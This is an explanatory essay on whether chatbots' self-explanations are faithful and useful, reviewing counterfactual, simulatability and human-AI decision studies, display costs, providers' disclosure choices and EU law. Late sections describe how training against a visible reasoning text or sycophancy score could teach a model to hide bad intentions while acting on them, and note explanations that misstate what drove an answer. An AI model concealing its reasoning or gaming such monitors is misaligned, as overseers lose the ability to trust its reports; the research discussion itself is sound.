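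The new conversation is essential. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on several kinds of task, including school maths problems. In one problem, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When told to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. It answered 26 when given the revised problem in a new conversation.

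Across the seven models, the revised maths problems led to the intended answer only 0–13% of the time. The success rate was 42–99% for film reviews, which the model had to rewrite from positive to negative or the reverse. One model's success rate on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86% when the earlier conversation, which contained the target answer, stayed in its context. That answer should have been irrelevant to the arithmetic. A user who asked "So what would you say at 4%?" in the same chat might therefore get a confirmation that they would not get in a new chat.

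A counterfactual that flips the answer can still be uninformative if it changes far more than necessary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this by using tasks with few enough possible inputs to try them all. In one, the model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The team ran every combination, so they knew where the model's answer changed. They then calculated how far each proposed counterfactual overshot the nearest one that would have worked:

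excess distance = (distance to the proposed change) − (distance to the smallest change that works)

They scaled distances so that the full span of the data equals 1. For the loan, suppose rates run from 0% to 20% and the chatbot's advice switches to investing at 5%. If the current rate is 8%, a proposal of 1% would change the advice, but it moves the rate by 7 points when 3 would be enough. The excess distance is 4/20, or 0.2. A proposal of 7% moves the rate by only 1 point, but it would not change the advice.

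The seven models in this study made both kinds of error. When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the proposals for the income task changed the answer 97% of the time on average but were often too large. On a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 always succeeded but overshot by an average of 0.42. When it needed to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the data, with four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in only 15% of cases.

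Random variation in the models' answers does not explain these failures. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the proposals that had originally failed did so under every wording. Neither more capable models nor models that reasoned first were clearly better. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but the user should still treat "4%" as a guess. The user could try 3%, 5% and 7% in new conversations to see where the advice changes.

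### Predicting a model from its explanation

An explanation might still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do next, a property called simulatability. Researchers measure it by showing people a question and the model's answer, then asking them to predict the model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation.

Hong and Roth ran this test with 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). Participants saw yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered, such as whether all birds fly, and predicted its answer to a changed version, such as whether some birds do. They predicted first without an explanation and then with one. Hong and Roth changed the questions in seven ways, and the effect of the explanations depended on the type of change.

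| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed "all" to "some", or similar | 82% | 84% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

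Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the overall gain was only about 14 more correct predictions in 700. That could easily be chance, and people might have improved a little just from seeing the question again. Language models in the same role gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, so the explanations evidently contained useful information that the human participants mostly failed to use.

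Participants' comments on their predictions suggest why. They did well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. For example, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and one participant used this to predict its answer about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a vivid but irrelevant detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that the model would call police work dangerous.

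A larger study used only language models as predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as judging whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the answers for similar cases. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement each model's explanations delivered:

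gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also worked better than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones.

But 5–15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Under its stated principle it would have carried on again, and its explanation didn't indicate that the victims' sex mattered.

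Both studies used questions with two possible answers, which are easier to predict than advice. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested longer outputs from GPT-4 Turbo in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They split each explanation into single points, then checked how many of these appeared in the model's output for new inputs where the explanation applied. For news summaries, 81–89% did. For medical suggestions, only 51–59% did, so if the model explained that certain symptoms called for certain steps, a new patient with those symptoms would get only about half of those steps. The medical figure is rough, because people checking the split found it accurate for only 57% of the medical explanations. The savings question is more like the medical task than the news task, since the advice depends on details of the person's situation.

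### How an explanation can predict without being faithful

These results fit with the doubts about faithfulness because an explanation can describe a model's behaviour correctly without describing what produced it. Suppose the chatbot recommends paying off the 8% loan and explains that the loan costs more than an investment is likely to earn. A user who reads this will predict that it would also recommend clearing a credit card debt at 20%, and will probably be right. The prediction could be right even if the model never compared the two rates and had simply learned to recommend paying off debts, because that habit leads to the same advice as the stated reason for most debts. The advice would differ for a 2% loan, where a model with this habit would still recommend repayment even though the stated reason supports investing.

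A study can therefore find that explanations help on average if most of its test questions are like the credit card and few are like the 2% loan. Hong and Roth's table shows that the choice of questions strongly affects the result. The two sides also use different standards. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. The injection and hint experiments test whether an explanation identifies what caused a particular answer, which is a stricter standard. Hong and Roth say explicitly that they don't claim the explanations they studied meet it.

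The advantage of a model's own explanations over those of other models suggests that they contain something specific to that model. The same trained tendencies shape both a model's answers and the reasons it gives, so a model that usually favours caution may also tend to write about caution, and could do so without inspecting its activations. Such explanations may be good enough for predicting future advice, but they are much less useful to someone who suspects that one particular answer depended on their gender or on a remark about their brother.

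### What visible reasons do to confidence

In Hong and Roth's study, people's confidence in their predictions of what the model would say rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 once they saw the explanations, while their accuracy rose by two percentage points. They weren't rating whether the model's advice was good, but it is still worrying that the explanations made them feel they understood the model when their predictions barely improved.

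Explanations can help when the original answer is wrong, provided the reader notices the flaw. Hong and Roth used language models as judges, which often predicted that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Explanations reduced this tendency most when the first answer was wrong, by 20–30 percentage points on questions that language models had rewritten. People may find such flaws harder to spot, since explanations for wrong answers are often self-consistent, as in the ChatGPT experiment described earlier. Sarkar also cites research in which people trusted explanations that contained no information.

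He proposes that when a user asks for an explanation, the chatbot should say that it is incapable of explaining its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its previous answer. Given the introspection experiments, "incapable" is too strong, and "this may not be how I reached the answer" would fit the evidence better. Offering arguments suits the savings question well, because the user can check an argument that a loan at 8% costs more than a savings account pays, even without knowing whether the chatbot really put safety ahead of growth.

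## Whether explanations improve users' decisions

A user who feels surer of a chatbot's advice after reading its reasons may not make a better decision. Information about the model helps only if users notice and understand it, and if it then lowers their trust in wrong answers or raises their trust in right ones. The benefit also has to be worth the time they spend reading and checking.

### What a warning is worth

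Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions and 20 of its answers are wrong. A display flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, which makes 10 useful warnings and 8 false alarms. If each check takes two minutes and always settles the matter, the user spends 36 minutes and avoids 10 errors:

time saved = 10 × (cost of an error) − 18 × 2 minutes

The user saves 264 minutes if an error takes 30 minutes to fix, but loses 6 minutes if it takes 3, and would then have done better to ignore the display.

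Users would sometimes do better to check every answer, which takes 200 minutes and catches all 20 errors. If each missed error loses them 30 minutes, checking everything saves a net 400 minutes, compared with 264 for following the display. With these numbers, following the display is best only when a missed error loses between 3.6 and 16.4 minutes. Checking nothing is better below that range, and checking everything is better above it.

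The savings question is well above that range. Looking up the loan's interest rate takes a couple of minutes. If the loan charges 9% and an investment returns 5%, investing the $8,000 instead of paying off the loan costs about $320 in the first year. The user should look up the rate whatever the display shows.

The calculation also assumes that people act on every warning and stay alert to errors in answers without one. If the absence of a warning led users to accept four wrong answers they would otherwise have caught, the display would prevent only six errors on balance. Each error would then have to waste more than six minutes for the display to save time overall.

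The recent trials of internal-state displays by Karny and colleagues and Lincroft and colleagues did not measure users' decisions, so the evidence has to come from experiments on other kinds of explanation, often for AI systems much simpler than a chatbot.

### Experiments with simpler systems

Early studies often found that explanations made people more accurate. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, even when they had its help. An explanation could therefore raise people's scores just by leading them to copy the AI. Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online, of whom about 100 per condition passed the screening. Participants either classified beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or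 answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence did better than either, at 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation, people got 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

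The team also tried showing people the argument for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its doubtful recommendations, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested something close to a display of priority weights. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. In the first experiment, people who saw a two-feature version with its weights were the best at guessing what the formula would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature version with hidden weights,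 even though copying the predictions would have made their estimates of ordinary apartments more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. Participants who could see the weight for bathrooms had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet they corrected the price less than those who could not see it. The displayed weights were exact and complete, which weights fitted to a chatbot's choices cannot be, so this was an unusually favourable test of whether showing weights helps.

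The damage from a wrong suggestion can be much larger. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by flavour and carbohydrate content. It identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see it, which the researchers intended to make them think. The table shows how often each group picked the right ingredient to remove.

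| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Suggestion and explanation after a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The AI helped overall, but people who received its wrong suggestions did far worse than people who had no help (8% versus 49%). Every suggestion came with an explanation, so this drop shows the effect of both together. Still, the explanations didn't protect people from the wrong suggestions.

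### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, which can be read like Cohen's d) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

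The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One study in their collection used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

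Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the pooled experiments differed in many other ways and many poor explanations could hide the effect of a few good ones. But it agrees with Bansal and colleagues' findings.

For an end user, comparing AI help with working alone is often more relevant. The person with $8,000 has to make the decision anyway, and doesn't know whether the chatbot is better at it than they are. People usually decide better with AI advice than alone, but it is much less clear that adding an explanation to the advice helps further.

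### Reasons and sources in a chatbot's answer

The closest evidence on chatbots comes from the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In it, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without a paragraph of supporting reasons, and with or without links to three sources. The researchers had checked that the sources were real and relevant. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

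| What Theta showed | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and reasons | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, reasons and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Showing reasons made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether or not it was right. Showing sources helped people both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. The scores in the last column are low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people got wrong without help.

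Which design is better depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If it were right half the time, people would average 52.6% accuracy with sources alone and 51.5% with reasons and sources. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would average 69.2% with sources alone and 74.2% with both. The two designs give equal accuracy when the chatbot is right about 57% of the time, and a good chatbot should be well above that on most factual questions. Adding reasons can therefore raise users' average accuracy while making them more likely to be misled when the chatbot is wrong. The average may matter less to someone who asks only one question about a large sum of money.

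Some of Theta's reasons contradicted its answer. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but the reasons below it gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the reasons were inconsistent in this way (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when they were consistent), but they still accepted most of these answers.

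### Why explanations fail to protect people

One cause is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is. Results from the Theta experiment fit this. Even when Theta was wrong, its reasons raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. When Theta was right and gave no sources, its reasons also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%, and the drop was almost as large when it was wrong. This could hurt someone who asked the savings question, because a follow-up question might have brought up the interest rate.

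Too much information can also distract people from the case they are judging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected this after their participants overlooked the three-bathroom apartment. In another experiment, they showed some people a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Everyone's estimates improved, and the difference between people who could and could not see the weights was no longer significant. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights had also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

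Anchoring is another possible explanation for the results of the first two experiments. Participants had to guess the formula's prediction before giving their own price, and those who could see the weights guessed more accurately, which may have anchored them to the formula's mistake. When participants wrote down their own price before seeing any formula, the visible weights did no harm. But the weights did harm again in the last experiment, where nobody guessed the prediction, so anchoring cannot be the full explanation.

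Many people don't check an AI's sources. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and those who did spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Buçinca and colleagues showed that extra effort can help even when the explanation stays the same. Delaying the AI's suggestion or hiding it behind a button raised participants' accuracy from 8% to 27% on questions the AI got wrong. However, people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its display by user ratings could easily end up with the one that protects users least.

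### Answers that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple account of the mixed results, arguing that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Suppose an AI claims that there is a route through a maze. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the claim or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the user can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than searching for a route.

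If checking were perfect, users would accept every right answer and work out the rest for themselves. With an AI that is right a share a of the time, and a user who is right a share h of the time when working alone, the result would be

combined accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

An AI that was right 80% of the time would raise a user's accuracy from 50% to 90%, if the questions it got wrong were no harder for the user than the others. Even an AI that was right only 10% of the time would raise a user's accuracy from 80% to 82%, because its mistakes would do no harm.

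Most explanations don't let people verify the AI's answer. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive shows what it responded to, but the reader still has to read the review to know whether the AI is right. Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, showing the AI's confidence without an explanation also worked.

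The results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so the list illustrates their theory more than it tests it. The later Theta experiment is a fairer test. It was sources that reduced errors when Theta was wrong, and sources let people verify an answer, which fluent reasons mostly do not. People who had sources and received a wrong answer were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they did not. But they chose whether to click, so those who opened a source might have been more careful anyway.

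Those figures also show that giving people a way to check answers is not enough. Most people did not use it, and most of those who did still gave the wrong answer. When people saw reasons beside the sources, their accuracy on questions Theta got wrong fell almost to the level of people who saw only the answer.

Other results show that getting people to think about the case in front of them can also help. The message about the unusual apartment and the 30-second wait both did this without verifying anything. Fok and Weld's claim therefore needs a small extension, because a display can help by showing people where to direct their effort as well as by making an answer easy to check. Directing their effort still helps only if they can do something useful once they look.

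Financial advice can never be fully verifiable, because nobody knows what an investment will return. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by what the person could reasonably expect beforehand. Someone who follows sound advice to invest and then loses money in a crash has relied on the AI badly by the first standard and well by the second. A display should be judged by the second standard, and it can help the user check the basis of the advice, such as the interest rate and the arithmetic.

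### Applying this to the three views

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation that makes the answer easy to check can help even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer, and that a faithful explanation can be useless if it doesn't make the answer easy to check.

A view of internal states helps users check advice only when it shows something they can compare with the facts. They can't do this with a sycophancy score of 0.4. They can tell whether the model has assumed the wrong gender for them, but this matters only when the advice depends on gender. Seeing the loan rate the model assumed would be much more useful, since users could compare it with their loan statement, but verbalizers often invent such details.

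Showing users alternative answers doesn't verify any of them, which may be why the conflicting passages about Nobel laureates made people more sceptical but no better at spotting errors. Fok and Weld give the example of a user deciding which of three maze exits has the shortest route. Drawing the route to one exit proves little, but they conjecture that drawing the shortest route to each would let the user compare them. For the savings question, the equivalent would be to show what each option would earn or save under stated assumptions, instead of two confident recommendations side by side.

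Priority weights help users' decisions least, because knowing that a chatbot puts twice as much weight on caution as on directness does not help anyone work out whether to pay off a loan. Knowing the weights could help users predict the chatbot's behaviour, as the apartment weights did, or decide to ask for a blunter answer. For questions of taste or values, there may be no correct answer to verify, and a user might reasonably want to know whether the chatbot's priorities match their own, though none of these experiments tested that use.

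### Who stands to gain

People who already know something about the subject probably gain most. The pooled experiments support this for AI advice in general. For explanations, the best hint comes from the book-review task in Bansal and colleagues' study, where the AI mostly made mistakes on reviews that people found easy. Explaining the AI's recommendation improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, which did not happen on the other two tasks. The same may hold for a display of a chatbot's internal states, but that is conjecture.

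People who enjoy mental effort may benefit more from displays that demand it. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, displays that made people think raised the share of cases in which they chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. The share rose from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on the trait, and from 3% to 6% among those who scored low, though the smaller rise could be chance. On the easier task of choosing what to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount. Demanding displays could therefore widen the gap between users, mainly on harder problems.

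Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis also found significantly better results when people created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose between fixed options (g = 0.19 against −0.27), although the gain for creative tasks was not clearly different from zero. Someone writing a wedding speech can judge a draft by reading it and take a line from each of five versions. Alternative answers seem likely to be most useful for creative tasks, but the analysis did not test displays of alternatives.

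The case for concentrating on expensive mistakes is based only on arithmetic. Bansal, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Buçinca and their colleagues did not vary how much an error cost, and neither did the Theta experiment. People might check more carefully when their own $8,000 is at stake than they did for a few dollars in an online study. But they might also want reassurance more, and a fluent explanation would give it to them.

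## What it takes to offer these views in a product

Even a display that could prevent an expensive mistake has to be affordable, and someone with access to the model has to be willing to show it. The law sometimes requires companies to explain automated decisions, but this rarely covers a chatbot's advice.

### What each view costs

Trait scores take very little extra computation once the directions exist. The model already computes the activation, so each score requires only the dot product of that activation and the trait's direction. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so scoring six traits takes about 25,000 multiplications, whereas processing one token takes about 8 billion. A dashboard like TalkTuner needs slightly more computation because the model has to process a short unfinished sentence for each attribute.

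Most of the work comes earlier, in generating and judging hundreds of replies to find each direction. A company would probably have to repeat this whenever it replaced the model.

Showing alternative answers takes more computation because the model has to generate them. Twenty answers of 500 tokens each take 10,000 tokens. The software can generate them in parallel, so the user need not wait 20 times as long, but it also has to group them, which takes 380 checks if it compares every pair in both directions.

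Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences, take more compute than any other way to view internal states. According to Anthropic, they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to run them over every token of a long transcript. At 200 tokens per activation, describing one activation for each token of a 500-token answer takes 100,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute, since it requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model.

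The table compares how much extra text each view requires for one 500-token answer. It also shows who could supply each view if the company kept the model's parameters private.

| View | Extra tokens generated | Who can supply it for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Six trait scores | 0 | The developer |
| Description of one activation | 200 | The developer |
| Description of an activation at every token | 100,000 | The developer |
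| Next-token probabilities | 0 | The developer, or others if it releases them |
| 19 more answers to the same question | 9,500 | Anyone who can query the model |
| 20 answers after deleting each of ten phrases | 100,000 | Anyone who can query the model |
| Priority weights for one topic | 0, after thousands of test choices | Anyone who can query the model |

If the model's output cost $10 per million tokens (an invented price), the original answer would cost half a cent, the 19 alternatives about 10 cents and the full set of descriptions $1. That is little to pay for help with an $8,000 decision. But a company that answered a million questions a day would spend $1 million a day if it produced the full set for every question, so it would probably offer descriptions only on request, or describe just the activation before the reply.

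Trait scores take almost no compute, but another answer to the savings question, this time using the loan's actual interest rate, would help the user far more. A designer who considered only compute would therefore choose the wrong display.

### Who has access

Anyone can read the activations of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. Outsiders need the developer to give them access to a closed model's activations. An independent company could run a user's conversation through an open model and show that model's activations instead, but the display would describe a different model from the one giving the advice. The two models might represent the user differently, for example as a student in one and a retiree in the other.

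Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. It has also released training code and trained autoencoders for several open models, and anyone can try the autoencoders on the website Neuronpedia. However, this release doesn't let Claude's users read the activations behind their own conversations.

Outsiders can supply alternative answers and fitted priorities more easily because these require only the model's outputs. A consumer group could ask a chatbot the savings question hundreds of times and publish the results. But it would have to use the same version and settings as the public and repeat the work after each update.

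### What providers have chosen to show

Companies have had to decide whether to show a model's reasoning text more often than any other part of its hidden output. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, describes how their choices differed. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it showed end users only a summary of the reasoning. Developers who built products on o1 didn't get even the summary, although they paid for every token of the reasoning. DeepSeek then showed users the full reasoning text of its R1 model. The feature was very popular and put pressure on Western companies to follow.

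By June 2025, Anthropic showed the full text, while OpenAI gave a summary after a verification process. Companies can change these policies with any release, so the examples show the range of options rather than what each chatbot displays now. Outsiders who see only a summary cannot tell what it leaves out, and the post reports that no tools existed for checking how faithful the summaries were.

Companies that release token probabilities usually provide them to developers through a programming interface, not in the chat window. Some chatbots have a memory page that lists facts saved from earlier conversations. The page contains stored text, though it can look like a view of the model's picture of the user. It might list "has a student loan" without showing that the model is treating the user as young and cautious. Deleting an entry removes that fact from later conversations, but the model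 can still infer from the user's writing that they are young and cautious.

### Reasons for withholding

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning partly because it feared copying. A competitor can train a smaller, cheaper model on a larger model's reasoning, a practice called distillation. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of using distillation to build R1. Full token probabilities raise a similar concern, because they show how the model ranks every possible next word. But a competitor would learn very little about writing good answers from six trait scores, and anyone can already collect alternative answers by asking the same question repeatedly. Anthropic showed its model's reasoning text in 2025 even though it also had competitors.

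*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* suggests giving different groups different levels of access. Businesses with critical applications would get full reasoning text, researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they could audit. This would limit copying, but it leaves out ordinary users, such as someone with a loan.

A display can also reveal sensitive guesses about the user. Some participants in the TalkTuner trial were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's picture of them, and a correct guess about income or health could embarrass someone who shares a computer. A company can keep the display off until the user asks for it, leave out the most sensitive attributes, and avoid storing the scores. But the model can still use a hidden guess, and if the display leaves out an attribute, the user can't find out whether it affected the advice.

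Companies may also worry that these views would help people manipulate the system. Someone trying to get around a safeguard normally sees only whether the model refuses. A live score of the model's suspicion would also show them whether each attempt was getting closer, so companies have good reason to keep safeguard-related scores private. That risk does little to justify hiding other information, such as that the model assumed the user was a man or that it often gives different advice about the same loan.

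The last worry is that companies will train the model to make the display look good. This worry was OpenAI's other reason for hiding o1's reasoning. If users could see the reasoning, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model not to write unpleasant passages. The model might then learn to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning while still acting on them.

The same could happen to a sycophancy score. In the earlier example, the direction (2, 1) and the activation (1, 2) give a score of 0.8. If training moved the activation to (−1, 2), the score would fall to zero. But if the flattery had depended on the second number, the replies would be just as flattering as before, and the bar would be most misleading when the company had its best score to advertise.

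This is the most serious of the four objections, but it supports restrictions on training more than secrecy. A company could show the score, refuse to train against it, and have people rate the replies for flattery to check that the score still matches their ratings. Users would have to trust the company to do this, unless an outside auditor could inspect the training. Hiding the score wouldn't remove the temptation to train against it, because the company could still do so to improve its internal reports.

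### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes an important decision about them by automated means alone. The main ruling on the meaning of this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria, known as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances as too weak. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard the dispute, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more.

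The Vienna court's expert thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this standard, because people could not readily understand it. But the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

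The Court also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person requesting it may see. An AI company could not refuse a valid request merely by calling its model a trade secret.

The user who asks the savings question has no such right, because the chatbot only gives advice and the user makes the decision. That would change if a bank let a model refuse the user a loan, and it could change even if the model only produced a score. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an article by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under an earlier ruling the score counts as the decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus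 enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the proposals were still under negotiation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

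It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the Act with the changes that took effect on 27 July 2026. On a literal reading, the right already applies, because the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026 and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, lists 11 changes without mentioning Article 86.

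But the amendments postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't cover its existing credit-scoring system for now, and perhaps for years. The text supports both readings, so courts or regulators may have to settle this.

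The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes guidance on explaining AI decisions. One part, *Task 3*, advises organisations to use "black box" models, which include neural networks, only with suitable explanation tools, and to tell people that the tools' explanations are incomplete. It also advises organisations that handle social or demographic data to favour models that people can interpret directly. On that advice, a lender should hesitate to use a large language model for lending decisions, however good the accompanying display.

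### Whether the three views would satisfy these duties

Suppose a language model refuses someone a loan. A trait score would not explain the refusal, because it doesn't show which of the applicant's data the model used. A probe might show that the model had inferred "low income", but the company would still need evidence that the inference affected the decision, since the Court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". A description from a natural language autoencoder could include a reason, but these descriptions contain too many false claims for a company to rely on them.

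Displaying inferences could create new duties. The Court notes that data a company generates about a person can count as personal data. If a lender ran a probe and stored "low income, 80%" under an applicant's name, the applicant could probably demand to see that entry. It is less clear how this would apply to an activation that nobody had read or labelled.

Priority weights look closer to what the law requires, but they may not match the decision they are meant to explain. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted her data equally, which did not fit the result. The Court held that the company would have to explain the difference if her actual profile differed from what that account implied. Weights that researchers fit to a language model's choices also sometimes favor the option the model rejected, so a loan applicant could receive weights that imply approval along with a refusal.

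Alternative outputs have the best chance of working in a product, provided that the company changes the applicant's data instead of only repeating the same question. Suppose a model refuses a loan to someone who earns €1,800 a month. In repeated tests, it approves the loan in 4 of 20 runs at that income and in 17 of 20 at €2,100. These results show the applicant roughly how much income mattered, and that the refusal was partly luck, which is a good reason to contest it. The company has to run these tests rather than ask the model what would have changed its answer, because models are poor at explaining this.

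Even a successful test wouldn't fully satisfy Article 86, because the applicant also has a right to know what role the AI played, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the refusal or just signed it. That information comes from the bank's procedures and isn't in any view of the model.

### Dependence on experts

Some critics think individual explanations are the wrong goal. In *Beyond Transparency*, which examines government decisions, Pamuk argues that explanations can help people get what they want while giving others more power over them.

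Pamuk has one objection to the kind of explanation the Court suggested, which describes what would have changed the result. She imagines a child protection algorithm that lists what parents must do to keep their child. The list might include attending appointments or moving house. The parents have little choice but to comply, even if the advice makes no sense to them, and they can't examine the reasoning behind it. Whoever chooses which of several possible changes to list also gains influence over how the family lives. When parents comply, they make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which makes it harder to reform.

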